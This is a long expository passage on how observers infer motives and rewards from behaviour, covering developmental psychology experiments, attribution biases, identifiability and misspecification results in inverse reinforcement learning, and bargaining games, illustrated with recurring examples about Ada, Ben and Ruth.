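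That conclusion rests partly on the absence of an effect, and infants could have lost track when a new character appeared. Pepe and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in which a helper assisted three targets equally often but favoured B over A and C over B. The infants then saw the helper choose between A and C, a pair they had never seen together. Pepe and colleagues report that the infants used the earlier choices to judge how much the helper cared about each target. In effect, these infants kept a separate λ for each relationship. Ben should do the same with Ada, because her kindness to her sister is only weak evidence of how she feels about him.

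None of this shows that infants understand helping as the planning model defines it, as an action meant to raise somebody else's expected reward. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12-month-olds. The infants first saw a helper open a shorter path to a strawberry for another character. Later the helper removed either an obstacle in that character's way or one that blocked nothing. The infants looked for about as long at both, and the data were roughly nine times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. Yet infants of the same age looked much longer when the character took a pointless detour to the strawberry. They understood that someone who wants a strawberry should take the shorter path, but showed no sign of expecting a helper to shorten it.

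By the age of three, children could pick out which of two characters had helped, even though both had moved obstacles in similar ways. But when asked to help someone themselves, they did not reliably clear the shorter path. So the concept in the planning model may describe preschool children and adults fairly well, but it would be unwise to assume that children are born with it.

### Learning what someone values

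Ben has known Ada for longer than a 16-frame video lasts, and a study by Stanley and colleagues comes closer to his situation. Participants watched the same individuals make many choices about who got how many points, and predicted each one's next choice. In the first experiment, 83 students watched four computer-controlled characters with fixed values. The utilitarian character had λ = 1, the selfish one λ = 0 and the competitive one λ = −1. The fourth, which the researchers call masochistic, tried to lose points and did not care what the other player got.

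A single choice gave little evidence of which character had made it. The utilitarian, selfish and competitive characters all gained 4 points every time they could do so by making the other player lose 2. The utilitarian and masochistic characters both made the generous-looking choice to lose 2 points when the other player would gain 4, but the masochistic character did so because it wanted to lose points, and the other player's gain was incidental.

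Stanley and colleagues modelled the observer with the Utility Bayesian Model, which starts with a probability distribution over the weights a person might put on their own points and on the other person's, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. They scored this and competing models on the predictions people actually made, with lower scores for models that gave those predictions more probability. The Bayesian model scored 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that kept its starting distribution throughout and 12,058 for one that used only the latest choice.

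Those two models are weak comparisons. With 83 people making 160 predictions each, a model that gave 50% to every answer should score about 9,200, better than either of them. The study's own random baseline scored 13,272, so it must have predicted worse than that. A better test is the comparison with more than 15,000 models in which observers sort people into a few types, such as selfish or competitive. The best of these scored about 8,470. On average, the Bayesian model gave a probability of about 65% to each answer people chose, and the best model with types gave about 53%. People seem to place others on a continuous scale and adjust as they go, at least when they see many clear choices. Stanley and colleagues allow that people may fall back on types when they have less information or more to think about.

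Simulations suggest how much such an observer could learn at best. One program made choices and another applied Bayes' rule to them, and after 24 rounds the observer's estimates of altruism had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values. The correlation was above 0.9 for consistent choosers and nearer 0.8 for erratic ones. This is encouraging for Ben, but the simulated observer's model contained every motive the choosers had. Neither the programs nor the people had to allow for the possibility that a choice was meant to win a favour.

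In the second experiment, 73 students played each other, taking turns to choose and to predict. Unlike the maze experiment, this one had real preferences to compare with people's expectations. The students correctly expected others to care mostly about themselves. They also expected others to mind being behind (envy) more than being ahead (guilt), but the choosers minded being ahead more. An observer who starts with this mistaken belief may read a generous choice as something less friendly until she has seen enough evidence to correct it.

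### Errors that lean one way

Some errors in people's judgements don't average out, because they go mostly in one direction. Psychologists have studied two that affect how people judge motives.

One is the *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer character from acts that circumstances forced. If an instructor orders a student to write an essay in favour of Fidel Castro, the student will write it whatever he thinks of Castro. Like Ada's push, the essay is about equally probable either way, so it should not change the reader's opinion of him. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) asked people to read such essays and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). When the writers had chosen their side, the average estimates were 59.6 for those who defended Castro and 17.4 for those who attacked him. When the readers knew that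 the writers had no choice, the averages were still 44.1 and 22.9. Removing the choice halved the gap between the two averages, when it should have removed nearly all of it.

Some of the remaining gap could be justified if people write more convincingly for a side they believe in, since a fluent essay would then be weak evidence of belief even when someone else picked the side. But the essay would have to be very revealing to justify a gap of 21 points on a 60-point scale. People would make the same mistake if they forgot that nurses and bailiffs are required to do what they do, and so judged a nurse to be kinder, or a bailiff crueller, than they really are.

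The essay experiments support the claim that observers make too little allowance for a constraint they know about. An observer who doesn't know about the constraint will do worse. The broader claim that people always attribute others' behaviour to character and their own to circumstances goes too far. Malle (2006), in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, pooled 173 studies of that claim and found average differences between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, which are close to zero.

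The other error is *hostile attribution bias*, a tendency to assume harm was intended when the reason for it is unclear. In a typical test, a child hears a story in which a ball hits him in the back and says whether the boy who threw it meant to hit him. Aggressive children say yes more often. *Hostile Attribution of Intent and Aggressive Behavior* (Orobio de Castro, Veerman and colleagues, 2002) combined 41 studies of about 6,000 children and found an average correlation of 0.17 between seeing hostile intent and being aggressive. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) extended this to 111 studies and again found a positive association, though results varied widely between studies.

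A correlation of 0.17 means that hostile readings account for about 3% of the variation in aggression between children, so a child's interpretation of the story is a poor guide to his behaviour. The correlation also doesn't show that the aggressive children are mistaken. If the story is ambiguous, it fits an accident and an attack equally well, and a child's answer can only reflect what he already believed about other children. A boy whose classmates often throw things at him has some reason to suspect that the next ball to hit him was deliberate, although he may also have made enemies by hitting back after earlier accidents. To show that his suspicion is a bias, researchers would need to know how often the people around him mean him harm, which they can't learn from a made-up story.

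## Would unlimited observation settle what an agent wants?

Most of the evidence about how people judge motives comes from short films and brief stories. Suppose an observer could instead watch Ada long enough to learn her complete policy. If only one reward function could produce that policy, the reward would be *identifiable*, and observation would be enough to work out what Ada wants. But usually many can, because an act can bring reward immediately or through what it leads to, and the observer sees only the act. The observer may also be wrong about how well Ada pursues her goals. And if Ben never changes his habits, the observer can't find out how much Ada's choices depend on them.

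### Does Ruth like washing up?

When Ruth's kitchen is clean, she can cook, which leaves it dirty, or order a takeaway, which leaves it clean. When it is dirty, she can wash up or leave the dishes. Her discount factor γ is 0.5 and her β is 2. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| Kitchen | Action | Washing up is a chore | Washing up is a hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Cook | 5 | 3 |
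| Clean | Order a takeaway | 2 | 2 |
| Dirty | Wash up | −1 | 3 |
| Dirty | Leave the dishes | 0 | 2 |

If washing up is a chore, Ruth does it because she wants a clean kitchen to cook in. A clean kitchen is worth 6 to her and a dirty one 2, assuming she chooses the better action from then on. Washing up therefore has a long-run value of −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2, and leaving the dishes has a value of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The long-run value of cooking is 6, and that of a takeaway is 5.

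If washing up is a hobby, a clean kitchen and a dirty one are both worth 6. In a dirty kitchen, washing up is worth 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 and leaving the dishes is worth 5. In a clean one, cooking again is worth 6 and a takeaway is worth 5. The better action is worth 1 point more than the alternative under either reward function, so Ruth cooks in a clean kitchen and washes up in a dirty one 88% of the time. Her choices in this kitchen therefore can't show whether she likes washing up, however many evenings we observe.

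There is a general recipe for making such pairs, which researchers call *reward shaping*. Choose any number φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

where E[φ(s′)] is the average of φ over the states the action might lead to. The hobby column comes from the chore column with φ = 0 for a clean kitchen and φ = −4 for a dirty one. Washing up, for instance, takes Ruth from dirty to clean, so its reward changes by 0.5 × 0 − (−4) = +4, from −1 to 3.

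Behaviour stays the same because the changes to the reward almost entirely cancel when added up over successive evenings. The first evening contributes γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀). The second, discounted once, contributes γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁). The two terms in φ(s₁) cancel, and so does every later term, which leaves only −φ(s₀). This depends on where Ruth starts, not on anything she does. The long-run value of every action in state s therefore changes by the same amount, −φ(s), and softmax choice depends only on the differences between these values.

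Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this recipe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because engineers often add rewards to guide a learning program and don't want to change what it ends up doing. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number can alter the best policy.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward an agent's behaviour leaves undetermined in a single known environment. Their agent gets a small bonus for being unpredictable, which makes softmax choice her best policy. Whatever values an observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the agent's behaviour. In the kitchen there are four rewards to find, but Ruth's policy supplies only two independent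 numbers, the probability that she cooks when the kitchen is clean and the probability that she washes up when it is dirty. That leaves two numbers free, one for each state.

An algorithm that must return a single answer has to choose those numbers somehow. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect give every state the same value, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted. Such a method would infer that Ruth enjoys washing up for its own sake.

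### What different environments reveal

On her last evening in the flat, Ruth no longer cares about the state of the kitchen tomorrow, so γ is effectively 0. If washing up is a chore, leaving the dishes is now better by 1 point, so she washes up only 12% of the time. If it is a hobby, she still washes up 88% of the time.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. An observer can recover the reward function up to a constant if she sees behaviour under that function with two different discount factors, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. She cannot recover the constant because adding 10 to every reward would not change what Ruth does. She can learn how much Ruth prefers cooking to a takeaway, but not whether Ruth's evenings are pleasant or miserable overall.

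*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run. Each pair of a state and an action in each of the two environments supplies one equation. The unknowns are the values of the states in each environment, so n states give 2n unknowns. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. Ruth's ordinary evenings and her last one give four unknowns and three independent equations, so the observer can identify her reward up to a constant. Changing only the wallpaper would not have helped, because it does not affect where her actions lead.

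Some facts about an agent's reward can't be learned from its behaviour, however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward function isn't identifiable if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Suppose Ruth's reward rises by 5 whenever the sun shines, whatever she is doing. She can't make the sun shine, so this affects none of her choices and no experiment on her behaviour could detect it. Similarly, if Ada can't influence Ben's luck, an observer couldn't tell directly from her actions whether his good luck pleases or annoys her. Not knowing this doesn't make her behaviour harder to predict, and Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which an observer can predict behaviour in a new environment without having identified the reward function.

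The observer also has to know how much each agent cares about the future. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that more reward functions fit when the discount factors (γ) are unknown. Without knowing Ruth's γ, the observer can't tell whether she plans ahead and dislikes washing up or never thinks past tonight and enjoys it.

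### An agent who always gets it wrong

These results assume that Ruth tends to choose what is better for her. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Softmax choice with β = 1 is one planner. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

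For the Ada who pushes the boulder to help Ben, the push has a net value of +1, so with β = 1 she pushes with probability 0.73. A perverse Ada could have the opposite rewards, so that the push is worth −1 to her, and a β of −1, so that she tends to pick whatever is worse for her. She would also push with probability 0.73, because softmax choice depends on the product of β and the value, and (−1) × (−1) = 1. When Ben is away, the push is worth −1 to the helpful Ada and +1 to the perverse one, and both push with probability 0.27. Losing the key or learning about the flower wouldn't make them behave differently either, because the two minus signs cancel in every situation.

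The same trick works for any agent. A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R behave identically everywhere. Stranger pairs of planner and reward function also reproduce Ada's behaviour. One planner ignores the reward function and carries out Ada's policy, so it can be paired with any reward function, including one that is zero everywhere. Another always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and can be paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ada does and 0 to everything else.

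Observing the agent in more environments can't help if its planner is unknown. Ruth's last evening was informative because the observer knew how Ruth's behaviour would depend on her rewards, and could compare what each reward function predicted. Without that knowledge, each reward function can be paired with a planner that makes the right prediction in the new environment too. Armstrong and Mindermann start by giving the observer the agent's entire policy, so there is no further behaviour to observe.

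This matters for a machine that tries to serve a person by learning her reward function from her behaviour. *Regret* measures the machine's failure as the gap between how well she could have done and how well she does. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

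### Isn't the perverse agent absurdly complicated?

Scientists also face infinitely many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. An observer could do the same and dismiss the perverse Ada as needlessly elaborate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails. They use the standard formal measure of simplicity, *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

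A program can produce Ada's policy by applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits her, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The strange pairs are barely more complex than the policy, because a short piece of code turns it into a planner that follows it whatever the reward is, or into a reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise. The perverse Ada's program is the helpful Ada's program with two minus signs added.

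A realistic account of Ada, meanwhile, has to specify which of her acts are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, and this information isn't in her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of *anchoring*, where an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they offered for chocolate and wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and each person, which makes the program longer. A preference for short programs would therefore favour the strange pairs over the realistic one.

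The first half of this argument is a proof, provided that the programming language is reasonable. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of Ada is a single character, but only if they already knew that account. The claim that realistic accounts are much longer is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples and with the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity could hardly rule out the perverse Ada, because describing her takes only two extra minus signs. They argue that counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

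### Assumptions people already share

The observer therefore needs assumptions that she can't derive from observation alone, about which rewards an agent is likely to have or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

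In one example, a shopper buys something after seeing a manipulative advert. She may be rational and want the product whenever she has seen the advert, or she may want what she always wanted and the advert bypassed her judgement. Both accounts correctly predict what she buys with and without the advert. Most people would choose the second, but they would be assuming that such an advert is more likely to interfere with someone's choices than to change what is good for her.

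People make judgements like this all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share normative assumptions, since their result applies to human observers too. This suggests the hopeful reply that an algorithm could adopt the assumptions people already make about each other.

This works against the perverse Ada, because nobody seriously believes that people consistently do the opposite of what they want. An observer who gives that hypothesis a probability of one in a million will still give it one in a million after watching Ada's whole life, but has no practical reason to worry about it.

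The reply is weaker when two plausible accounts compete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. An algorithm would have to choose whose assumptions to adopt, and whether to use those they held before or after hearing the argument.

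Shared assumptions can also be wrong. Readers of the essays about Castro tended to make the same error about writers who had no choice. An algorithm that learned its assumptions from those readers would make the same error, and their agreement would make it look like knowledge. When the students in Stanley and colleagues' study predicted each other's choices, they got the relative strength of envy and guilt backwards. The observer could correct a mistake like that by watching more choices, but only because she assumed that the students chose roughly what they wanted.

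So common assumptions seem good enough to establish that people generally pursue their goals, but much less reliable for identifying which goal someone is pursuing badly. How much damage a wrong planner does in practice depends on how wrong it is.

### When the other person never changes

Even if the observer has all the information assumed so far, including Ada's planner and discount factor, her reward may still depend on what Ben does. The observer only sees how she behaves given what Ben usually does.

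Suppose Ada has to decide each morning whether to push the boulder before she knows if Ben will go for a walk. He walks on 80% of mornings. With β = 1 she pushes 73% of the time, so the observer can work out that a push is worth 1 to her on average. She can't tell how that average breaks down:

| Ada's motive | Push when Ben walks | Push when Ben stays in | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1 | 1 | 1 |
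| Kindness | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Spite | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

In this version the flower is worth 2.5 to Ben, and Ada knows it. The kind Ada loses 1 by pushing and gains 2.5 if he walks. The spiteful Ada likes a clear path so much that pushing is worth 3 to her after subtracting the effort, but she loses 2.5 when Ben gets his flower because she dislikes his pleasure. As long as Ben walks on 80% of mornings, all three push equally often.

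Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result for softmax players, that an agent's behaviour fixes at most the reward for each of her own actions averaged over what the other player does. Their reason is that a reward function has an entry for each combination of Ada's action and Ben's, while her policy has only one probability for each of her own actions.

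If Ben walks every morning, we can't learn from Ada's behaviour what a push is worth to her when he stays in. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with two hunters who get 3 each if they both hunt stag, 1 each if they both hunt hare, and nothing if they hunt different animals. An observer who assumes that both play perfectly, and sees them always hunting stag, learns only that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The observer can't rule out a game in which a hunter who switches to hare keeps a payoff of 2 while the other's falls from 2 to −1. In that game, one hunter taking advantage of the other would be just as stable as the cooperation observed.

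The *feasible set* is the set of all reward functions that fit the observed play, and some researchers now try to estimate the whole set instead of picking one member. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, ask how much data that takes. In the worst case, with perfect players, no finite amount is enough. Suppose Ada is a perfect player. If she always pushes, pushing must be worth at least as much to her as not pushing. If she skips it even once in a million mornings, the two must be worth exactly the same to her. These cases lead to very different feasible sets, but no finite record is enough to distinguish "never" from "almost never". Barbara and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that nobody uses an action extremely rarely, or by allowing players to be slightly imperfect.

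The observer learns more from softmax choice, because the frequency of an action now reflects how much better or worse it is. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, one hunter has β = 0.5 and hunts stag 78% of the time, and the other has β = 1 and hunts stag 89% of the time. If the observer knows both values of β and that the payoffs are symmetric, she has two equations for two unknown payoff differences. Solving them gives the correct advantages, about 3 for hunting stag when the partner does and about 1 for hunting hare when the partner does. Without symmetry, she would have only one equation for each hunter's two unknowns and couldn't solve for them.

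Other work also has to add assumptions to get a unique answer. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies softmax players in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. If each player has three actions, there are nine payoffs to find and only four equations. The paper shows that the payoffs are uniquely determined if they depend on a small enough number of known features and the equations are independent. Freihaut and Ramponi get a unique answer, up to a constant, in the same kind of game by assuming that each payoff is the sum of one number for the player's own action and another for the opponent's. Under that assumption, pushing would add the same amount to Ada's payoff whether Ben walks or stays in. Only taste, of the three motives in the table, fits this, so the assumption would rule out the other two before the observer had seen anything.

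### The same rewards, different behaviour

One set of rewards can also support several stable patterns of play. With the payoffs above, two perfect players could settle on always hunting stag or on always hunting hare. An observer who saw them hunting hare might think they prefer to hunt alone, even though each would gladly hunt stag if he expected the other to join him.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider asking for reward functions that fit every equilibrium of the original game, but the observer sees only one equilibrium, and even computing one is generally intractable. They turn to softmax choice partly because they take it to guarantee a single equilibrium. It does for their two hunters, but not always. If both hunters had β = 5, they could settle into hunting stag either almost all the time or less than 1% of the time.

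An observer can learn more from the period before the players reach equilibrium. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, try to reconstruct a hidden rule, such as the one an online platform uses to pay its users. Different rules can lead to the same equilibrium, so An and Du use data from when the users are still learning. As the others' actions vary, each user's next move carries information about what she would have earned by acting differently. An and Du prove that, under softmax choice, such data can identify differences in payoffs. Their method still relies on an assumption about the planner, because it needs a model of how people learn.

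### Which ambiguity hides help and harm?

Reward shaping mostly affects the question of manipulation. Ada may push the boulder because she enjoys it or because it brings her closer to Ben's key, just as Ruth may wash up for its own sake or for tomorrow's dinner. A change in what the act leads to can show which explanation is right.

When a partner's habits are fixed, help and harm can look the same, as they did with the kind Ada and the spiteful Ada. In principle, the observer can still tell the two apart by waiting for Ben's habits to change. If he started walking on only 40% of mornings, the kind Ada would push less often (50% of the time) and the spiteful Ada more often (88%).

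The planner is the lasting difficulty because it includes the agent's beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, with a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same call because each is paired with a different belief about Bob's cards.

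The Ada who wants to harm Ben is in the same position. She pushes the boulder because she believes the flower is bad for him. If she is told that it isn't and believes it, she should almost never push, which would expose her. If she doesn't believe it, she will keep pushing 73% of the time, and the observer will keep thinking she is kind.

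## What goes wrong when a model treats every act as the actor's own preference?

No observer knows exactly how Ada's wants lead to her actions, so the practical question is whether a roughly correct model of her choices leads to a roughly correct reward. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between how people actually choose and how the observer models their choices. The observer might leave out Ada's concern for Ben, misjudge how patient she is, or assume she had options she didn't have.

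Mathematicians have worked out which of these mistakes can matter in principle. The best evidence of how large the errors are with real people comes from experiments in which economists gave people money and varied what they could do with it.

### Mistakes that do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an observer who has unlimited data but the wrong model of how the agent chooses. She infers a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if her model were right. Skalse and Abate compare this function with the true reward by two standards. The strict standard requires the inferred reward to rank every possible policy in the same order as the true reward, while the lenient one only requires the two to agree on which policies are best.

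By the strict standard, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong value of β. If Ruth makes coffee 88% of the time, an observer who assumes β is 2 will conclude that coffee is better by 1 point, and one who assumes β is 1 will conclude that it is better by 2 points. Halving β doubles all the differences between Ruth's options but doesn't change their order.

Even this mistake can matter once other people are involved. Suppose the observer thinks Colin chooses more carelessly than he does, and so infers preferences twice as strong as his real ones. If the observer then uses those preferences to explain why Ruth makes his favourite drink, she will estimate Ruth's altruism at half its true level.

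By the lenient standard, the softmax model gives the right answer for any agent who takes the best action most often and has some chance of taking each of the others. Someone might choose coffee 80% of the time and divide the rest equally between tea and cocoa, although he much prefers tea to cocoa. The observer will correctly identify coffee as his favourite, but she will think he likes tea and cocoa equally, so she will wrongly predict what he chooses when the coffee runs out.

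A model that assumes people always choose perfectly fails if their behaviour departs from that assumption in any way, even by the lenient standard. All the usual models fail if they are wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead.

The effect of ignoring altruism depends on how strong the altruism is. In the earlier example, Ruth prefers tea by half a point and Colin prefers coffee by a point and a half, so her effective reward favours coffee by 1.5λ − 0.5. An observer who ignores Colin will infer this effective reward and mistake it for Ruth's own taste. If λ is below a third, the observer will correctly conclude that Ruth prefers tea. If λ is above a third, the observer will wrongly conclude that she prefers coffee, and more data will increase the observer's confidence in that mistake.

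### A small mistake with a large effect

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that an observer whose discount factor was slightly wrong would infer a reward that was only slightly wrong. A year later, they proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this isn't guaranteed. The later paper replaces the two standards with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions have little to do with each other and are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate chose this measure because a small distance guarantees that an agent acting on the inferred reward will lose little of the true reward, relative to what is at stake, and a large distance means that it could lose a lot.

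They call the observer's model *ε-robust* to a particular departure if every reward function she could infer under that departure is within ε of the true one. (The full definition adds technical conditions, such as requiring her model to account for any behaviour the agent might show.) Their theorem about discounting is as follows.

Let f_γ be a model of choice whose predictions stay the same under reward shaping with discount factor γ. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ, f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where an agent's choice of action can ever affect what happens next, whatever discount factor we use to measure the distance.

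The softmax model meets the condition, as the example of Ruth's washing-up showed. The theorem puts no lower limit on the gap between γ₁ and γ₂, so a tiny error is enough.

Suppose Ruth can go to bed or stay up to watch a film. Going to bed is worth 0 to her, the film is worth 91, and being tired the next day is worth −100. With her true discount factor of 0.9, staying up has a long-run value of 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1, so with β = 1 she stays up 73% of the time. The observer knows that a tired day is worth −100 to Ruth but thinks her discount factor is 0.88. The observer therefore concludes that the film is worth 89, because 89 − 0.88 × 100 is also 1.

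Her estimate is only about 2% too low. But if she gives it to a machine that plans Ruth's evenings with the correct discount factor, the machine will calculate that staying up is worth 89 − 90 = −1 and turn off the television. If the film were worth 901 and the tired day were worth −1,000, a discount factor of 0.898 instead of 0.9 would have the same effect. The two large rewards nearly cancel, so a slight error in weighing one against the other is bigger than what is left over. Ada's plan to get the boathouse key has the same structure, with a loss now and a benefit later.

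A mistake about where actions lead can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives her 1 point for each of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives her 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1 point. If the rewards for moving left are the same with the signs reversed, she behaves identically under both functions. On a dry grid she would always move straight, so the first function would send her right and the second would send her left. An observer who is wrong about whether the grid is slippery may therefore be wrong even about which way the agent wants to go.

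Errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the observer's conclusion. If Ruth makes coffee on 50.5% of mornings but the observer estimates 49.5%, the observer will conclude that she prefers tea. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming a minimum size for rewards doesn't prevent this. The values of Ruth's film and her tired day are both large, but her choice still depends on a difference of 1.

These theorems are about the worst case, so a single reward function is enough to break a guarantee, even if the observer would have done well with most others. The distance also compares rankings and doesn't account for the absolute stakes, so a mistake about someone who is nearly indifferent counts as much as one about someone who cares a great deal. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out implausible rewards could restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward isn't ruled out too.

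Better models of choice do seem to help in practice. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many from psychology. The wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

### Fitting the past

An observer who doesn't know which model is right will probably prefer the one that predicts best. Steinhardt and Evans explain in a 2017 essay why this can be misleading. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues the goal and misses two days, it will score worse than the model that is completely wrong about what she wants.

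The difference appears when a shortcut becomes available. The first program predicts that she will carry on with the boring task, but she will take the shortcut. Now suppose Ada is pleasant to Ben for 99 days and asks for the key on day 100. An observer who thinks she is simply fond of him will predict her behaviour very well for the first 99 days.

A wrong model can also make someone look indifferent to something she cares about. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, and an observer has to infer how much finishing it is worth to her. A rational Alice would do the work on the first day or not at all, but she puts it off until the last possible day. After six days, an observer who assumes that Alice chooses optimally apart from some random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about finishing. When she does finish, the observer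 can explain her behaviour only by assuming a lot of noise, and the estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second observer, who allows that Alice may give too much weight to the immediate tedium of the work, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

On eight of the nine days, Alice does not do what would serve her best, which is more often than the softmax model allows for. People can also choose badly because they are misinformed. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk.

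The café-goer's real preference would show if she learned the opening hours, but seeing how someone acts in new situations doesn't always reveal what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many circumstances, but most people would still hesitate to conclude that a machine looking after his interests should offer him cigarettes.

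### Options the actor never had

A choice is evidence of preference only in relation to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

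To find out how much damage such mistakes do, they simulated a person showing a robot routes across a grid with patches of lava. The person chose the best route from one set of options, and the robot interpreted her choice as if she had chosen from a different set. They then measured regret, which here means how much worse the robot did than one that knew her real options.

The median regret was zero in every condition, so the mistake usually made no difference to what the robot did, but the averages varied widely. When the robot's list contained all the person's options plus others, including a better one that she didn't have, average regret was 0.228. When the list also left out some options that she did have, the average was 2.059, and regret reached 24.7 in one case. Each average comes from only 24 runs, and a few runs with very high regret account for much of the larger one.

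Suppose the only food in Ada's house is a stale loaf and a mouldy one, and she gives Ben the stale loaf. An observer who thinks she also has soup and cake will find this a bit mean. An observer who also doesn't know about the mouldy loaf will think Ada picked the worst food available, as someone who disliked Ben would. Similarly, in the simulations, the person's best route could be the worst of those the robot considered, and the robot then inferred that she was trying to spend as long as possible in the lava.

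Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure which options a person considered should assume a long list, because the worst errors occur only when the robot leaves out an option the person did consider. When the best option was on both the robot's list and the person's, assuming the person had considered too many options even helped slightly, with an average regret of −0.04. But they drew most of the lists at random, and real people overlook options more systematically. In a further test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot's failure to account for this produced a regret of 0.666.

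### Dividing ten dollars

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty in a laboratory, where they control people's options and the consequences. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. According to the review *Social preferences across different populations*, the average offer is about 40% of the money, and most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

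An offer of $4 out of $10 could come from generosity or from a selfish proposer who thinks the responder would refuse $2. In the *dictator game*, the second player has to accept whatever the first player gives, so a selfish first player has no reason to give anything.

*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared the dictator and ultimatum games with anonymous partners. More than half of the dictators gave something, and the average gift was roughly 20% of the money, considerably less than proposers offered in the ultimatum game. Doubling the sum from $5 to $10 didn't change the results, but the ultimatum results were not reproducible when the players weren't paid.

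With $10 to divide, two simple models make opposite errors:

| | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if offers are pure generosity | $4 | $4 |
| Prediction if everyone is purely selfish | close to $0 | $0 |
| Typical average | about $4 | about $2 |

An observer who reads ultimatum offers as generosity overestimates dictator gifts by about $2. An observer who assumes that all players are selfish and expect each other to be selfish underestimates dictator gifts by about $2 and ultimatum offers by about $4. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone could not explain what proposers did, but the dictator gifts are equally hard to explain by self-interest alone.

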